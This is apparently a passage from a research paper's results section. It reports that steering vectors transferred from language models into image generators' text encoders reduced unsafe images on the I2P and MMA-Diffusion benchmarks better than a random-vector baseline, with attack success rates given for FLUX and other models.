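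Three sources, four image generators and three kinds of map give 36 transferred vectors. All of them left fewer unsafe pictures than the random vector on both I2P and MMA-Diffusion, which is unlikely to be luck across so many combinations. On Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, where the random vector was most effective, all the ridge and neural-network vectors also preserved image quality better than it did, and disruption alone would not produce both results.

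The FLUX results are the hardest to explain without some correspondence. The random vector barely changed the attack success rate on I2P, lowering it from 0.307 to 0.281 on FLUX.1-schnell and raising it slightly on FLUX.1-dev. Most of the transferred vectors cut it by more than half. The random vector had a larger effect on MMA-Diffusion, lowering the rate on FLUX.1-schnell from 0.279 to 0.200, but the transferred vectors lowered it to 0.094 or less.

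Non-identifiability doesn't explain these results away either. It means that many vectors would work, but the random vector shows that most vectors in FLUX's text encoder don't. A map fitted on captions and encyclopedia articles still produced effective vectors from three different language models.

T5-XXL also differs from the source models, which makes the transfer more impressive. It is an encoder trained to fill in missing passages of text. It was not trained as a chatbot and does not refuse requests, so the transferred vector must have changed how T5 represented the content of the prompt.
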